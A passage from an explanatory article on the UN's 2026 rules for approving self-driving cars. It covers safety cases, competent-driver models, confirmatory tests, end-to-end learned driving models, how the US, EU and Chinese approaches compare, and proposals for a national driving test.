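On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules for approving self-driving cars. Driving tests are only part of the evidence the rules require. The forum voted on the same requirements twice because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members accept each other's approvals, so a company with approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty whose members, including the United States and China, don't have to accept each other's approvals and each decide how much of the text to put into their own law.

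Regulation 185 is due to take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. The United Nations (2026) sent members the formal notice on 30 July, giving them six months to object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, however, UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month.

### From application to approval

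Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis during the day on city streets with a 30 mph limit. It applies to the vehicle authority of a country in the 1958 treaty, such as RDW in the Netherlands. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide to the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, describes what the company must then provide.

Much of the other evidence concerns the company rather than the car. The company needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding whether software is ready and learning from incidents. The system must cover the cars from early development until they leave service, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. For cut-ins, an auditor might ask how the engineers found out how sharply local drivers move over, who can stop a release after a failed test, and whether anyone has ever done so.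 An audit may show that nobody at the company would notice if the car failed to brake in time, though it can't show that the car does brake in time.

The company also has to describe the operational design domain and show that its test tools are credible. A simulator can be credible for some purposes but not others. Because the Michigan simulator bypassed the car's sensors, it could support a claim about how Autoware responds to a cut-in, but not a claim that Autoware would detect the other car. One way to check a simulator is to run the same 20 cut-ins in simulation and on a track, then compare when and how hard the car brakes.

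The tests take place in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is enough. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of gap and closing speed, a track adds real sensors and brakes, and public roads add unscripted traffic. An annex to the regulation lists ways that other road users may behave, including animals. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures asked the drafters to include animals in the definition of road users as well, and some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

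All this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated domain. The part about cut-ins might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices when another vehicle starts to move over | Track runs and road recordings | Low sun may blind the cameras |
| It brakes in time whenever a good driver could | Simulation across the whole range, checked on a track | The software may behave differently between two tested cases |
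| It doesn't provoke cut-ins by the way it drives | Supervised miles on the real route | The route may change after approval |
| It stops carrying passengers when conditions leave its domain | Tests in which rain starts mid-journey | The car may recognise the rain too late |
| Updates will not undo any of this | The audited release procedure | Staff may skip steps when a launch is late |

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its five claims. If the claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77%.

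The authority then runs confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that collects documents about vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance in which the European Commission suggested that assessors choose scenarios based on the car's domain and the claims in the safety case. They could run some of these scenarios in simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE proposed saying that the tests are meant to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. Assessors who thought a scenario was missing could ask the company for more evidence.

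A small number of tests can be useful because the authority is checking the company's record, not trying to measure the car's failure rate. If 5% of the company's reported results were wrong, repeating 20 chosen at random would have a 64% chance of exposing at least one error, and repeating 59 would have a 95% chance. But if the authority uses the company's simulator, it may get the same wrong results.

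After approval, the company must monitor its cars, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authority. The cars must carry a recorder that stores safety-related data. Serious crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so the European Commission has been looking for other measures that might give it. It used records of American driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. That is a good score, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most of the moments flagged would still be harmless. A driverless car may also face dangers that following distance doesn't reveal.

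### The competent and careful driver

The regulation requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than matching the average driver and harder to measure, because there is no reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and asks each manufacturer to explain how it has applied that concept. A manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a driver in the same situation, define careful behaviour directly (for example, by setting a safe following distance), or do both. The guidance would not presume that any approach is better than another.

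The choice of model driver can decide whether a crash counts against the car. In the cut-in with an 8-metre gap and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, a model driver who needs one second to react has no gap left when the brakes come on, so the crash looks unavoidable. A model driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds still has 5.6 metres and can avoid the crash by braking at 5.7 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road. A company that used the slower driver could therefore excuse a crash that the faster driver would have avoided.

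Writing a driver model into law doesn't settle how a competent driver would behave either. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, describes two models of a competent and careful driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which a human driver had narrowly avoided a crash. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed three times. The other braked much earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers chose events in which the human had succeeded, and an equally good driver might have been less lucky. Still, it shows that two official models of a competent and careful driver can behave very differently.

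### Why there are no fixed pass marks

Regulation 157 also shows what a fixed pass mark looks like. As adopted in 2020, it required the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in whenever the gap d, measured just after that vehicle crosses the lane marking, satisfies

d > 0.35v + v²/12

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. In effect, the car gets 0.35 seconds to react and must then brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, it must avoid a crash if the gap is more than 8.1 metres. The rule also sets conditions, such as how long the sideways movement must have been visible, but anyone with a track and a stopwatch could check it.

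Regulation 185 says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that it sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests.

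Regulation 185 doesn't rely on tests alone, mainly because it covers far more than lane keeping. A single set of tests would have to suit a shuttle on a campus, a taxi in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway. Even a long list would leave out most combinations of conditions, and developers could tune their vehicles to the published tests. The preamble to the EU's 2022 rules, available on EUR-Lex, similarly explains that automated driving systems are so complex that manufacturers' documents must supplement the performance requirements and tests.

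The drafters also needed a text that would work both in countries where an authority approves a car before sale and in countries where the manufacturer certifies it. Both kinds of country can use a safety case, although in the second kind the manufacturer might not submit it to anyone before the car is on the road.

This approach gives the authority access to evidence that no outside tester could collect. The company knows what its cars have encountered on the road, which faults it has repaired and how often its simulator has been wrong. It also has to say in advance what the car is for and why the evidence is sufficient, so the authority can look for gaps in the reasoning as well as in the driving. A good safety case should prompt someone to ask what a Waymo car does when thousands of others are also waiting for remote help, which a test of cut-ins would not have done.

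This approach makes a pass less informative to outsiders. Two approved cars may have passed different tests and been assessed using different models of a careful driver, and much of the evidence will be commercially confidential. Knowing that both cars are approved may not help a member of the public work out which is better at avoiding pedestrians.

The system also depends heavily on the authority's skill. An official who can't find the weak point in a 1,000-page argument can do little except accept it or refuse on instinct. Because members of the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals, a company could apply to whichever authority asks the fewest questions, and every other member would have to accept the resulting approval. The UN forum has set up workshops where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. It is also preparing guidance, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance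 and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the earliest likely adoption date, about two months after the regulation takes effect.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials in September 2026 listed requirements in the text itself that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. They also suggested considering new requirements for what a car should do when it expects remote support and doesn't get it, which is close to what happened in San Francisco during the power cut.

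Monitoring also depends on companies reporting honestly. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given the American road-safety agency a false report about its accident in San Francisco, leaving out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Investigators can compare a company's account with the car's data recorder, but only if they know there is something to look for.

Fixed tests would not necessarily have been a better basis for approval, but the drafters could have kept the safety case and added a small set of compulsory tests with results that anyone could compare. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, sensibly treats the rules as the start of a framework that will change, not as a definitive validation of the technology.

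### Cars that run on a single learned model

Older driving software has separate parts for detecting other vehicles, predicting where they will go, and planning the car's path. Some companies now use an end-to-end design, in which a single learned model takes in sensor data and controls the car. Regulation 185 allows this because its rules don't favour any technology.

In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether such systems need special treatment. Japan accepted that they can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. But it worried that there is little visibility into how the model makes decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed listing the problems first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the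 rules.

The concern about accidents is the most serious for a system that relies on monitoring. If a car with separate software for detection and prediction hits a cyclist, an investigator can check whether the software detected the cyclist and, if it did, whether it predicted the wrong path. That narrows down the repair and suggests which other situations to test. With a single model, there may be no intermediate result to check. Some developers train their models to produce extra outputs, such as a map of nearby objects, but the driving may not depend on those outputs in the way an investigator assumes.

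Reproducing a model's decision after an accident depends partly on records. If the recorder has stored everything the sensors detected, and the company has kept the exact version of the software, engineers can feed the same data back in and see whether the model makes the same choice. They can also probe the model as other testers do, by removing a cyclist or changing the light and running it again, but with data from a real accident. Neither test is possible if the recorder stores only the car's speed and braking.

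The same month, the Netherlands proposed instead that companies be required to have an AI management system, alongside the systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Under this system, the company would control how it collects data, trains and checks its models, approves changes and monitors the results. Regulators would then not need special AI tests for each product, or a new approval each time the company updated a model.

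A rule like this could stay useful as the technology changes, and it would let companies release repairs quickly. If every update needed a new approval, cars might keep a known fault for months while regulators processed the paperwork. The rule also fits the way Regulation 185 already works.

But the FAA's objection to the draft aviation standard also applies to the Dutch plan, which would check the process more than the finished model. That matters most when a company updates the model. The plan would do little about Japan's concerns either, since even a well-run company may be unable to say why its model hit a cyclist. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies update without a full new approval, but require each version to pass a set of unpublished test cases before release. Those cases would not have to be specific to AI, since a test of how a car responds when another vehicle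 cuts in is the same however many models the car uses.

### America, Europe and China

The United States voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but the vote commits it to little. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of such a text, and can give notice if it decides it can't adopt it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy this regulation into its own.

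American manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can later test a vehicle, investigate it or require a recall. The standards cover brakes, lights and airbags, among other things, but none covers automated driving systems. A company can therefore meet every federal standard without any federal official having watched its car drive. Some states fill part of this gap. California, for instance, requires permits for driverless cars.

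On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments, due by 31 July 2027, on new guidance that it plans to publish in chapters. The proposed topics include safety management systems, safety cases, behavioural competencies and monitoring after deployment, so the guidance may resemble the UN rules, though it will be voluntary. For now, NHTSA relies mainly on evidence from after cars are on the road. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out a plan to reinstate, with changes, the collection of incident reports from companies.

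Self-certification allowed Waymo to build up the large record that is now the best evidence about any driverless fleet. A strict approval rule might have prevented this, because nobody could have supplied such evidence beforehand. Self-certification also allowed Cruise onto the same streets, and regulators learned of a flaw in how its cars responded to a collision after that flaw had injured someone.

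The EU requires approval before sale, and its own 2022 regulation, amended in 2026, combines tests with an audit, checks on simulation tools and reports from cars in service. The 2022 text also suggested one death per 10 million hours of operation as an acceptable risk, but let manufacturers justify other measures. By the 3/p rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure. At an average of 25 mph, this is 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026. A new applicant can't have such a record, so it can use the figure as a target in its safety case but can't confirm by testing that its system meets it.

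China may end up with more detailed rules than either. In January 2026, its representative told the UN drafters that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the UN draft and adds provisions. China already has a recommended national standard from 2022, GB/T 41798, which includes track tests of automated driving with traffic lights, pedestrians and vehicles cutting in. If China made such tests compulsory and kept the safety case, its authorities would have a minimum standard that is easy to compare and an argument about the risks the tests don't cover.

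### Should there be a national driving test?

Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan team, wants the United States to require automated vehicles to pass an independent national driving test, just as people must show an examiner that they can drive before they get a licence.

Such a test would at least catch the worst cars quickly. In 2025, Autoware met a pedestrian away from a crossing in 33 cases, and 26 of them ended in a collision. An examiner who picked five of those cases at random would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of seeing no collisions. Running five cases takes an afternoon on a track, and the examiner doesn't need to see the company's code or trust its records. The test would matter most for new companies, which haven't driven as many miles as Waymo and may not have its engineering expertise.

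A set test might also fit American law better than a safety case would. Congress requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and in 1972 an appeals court took this to mean that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions. A requirement that the car stop without touching the dummy nearly meets that definition, unlike a requirement that it be free from unreasonable risk. NHTSA has already written one such rule, its 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which requires cars to avoid hitting a test vehicle and a pedestrian dummy in set situations.

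That standard also suggests an answer to the worry that companies would train their cars to pass. It sets speed ranges for many of its tests, and a car has to pass at whatever speed NHTSA picks. A national driving test could likewise publish ranges of gaps and closing speeds, and the examiner could draw cases from them on the day. Training a car to handle the whole range would serve the purpose of the test.

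Other objections are harder to answer. A car that anticipates danger may avoid the emergency the examiner is trying to create, and blocking its sensors to force one may make the test unrealistic. Learned software can also respond differently in two runs that look the same to an examiner, so a company could argue in court that a failed result was not objective. Liu's statistical test would be even more open to that challenge because its traffic is randomly generated.

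The AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers, told NHTSA that it supports the UN draft's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. One fair concern is that a fixed test would be written for today's cars. The examiner would also have to decide how large an update must be before a car is retested.

The most important objection is that people would misunderstand a pass. A car can pass every case and still crash at many times the rate of human drivers, and a company with a federal certificate would be tempted to advertise it as proof of safety. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring the test before supervised service starts, and allowing driverless service only after a safety case and a record on the road. American states with graduated licences treat human learners similarly, at first barring them from driving late at night or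 carrying several friends.
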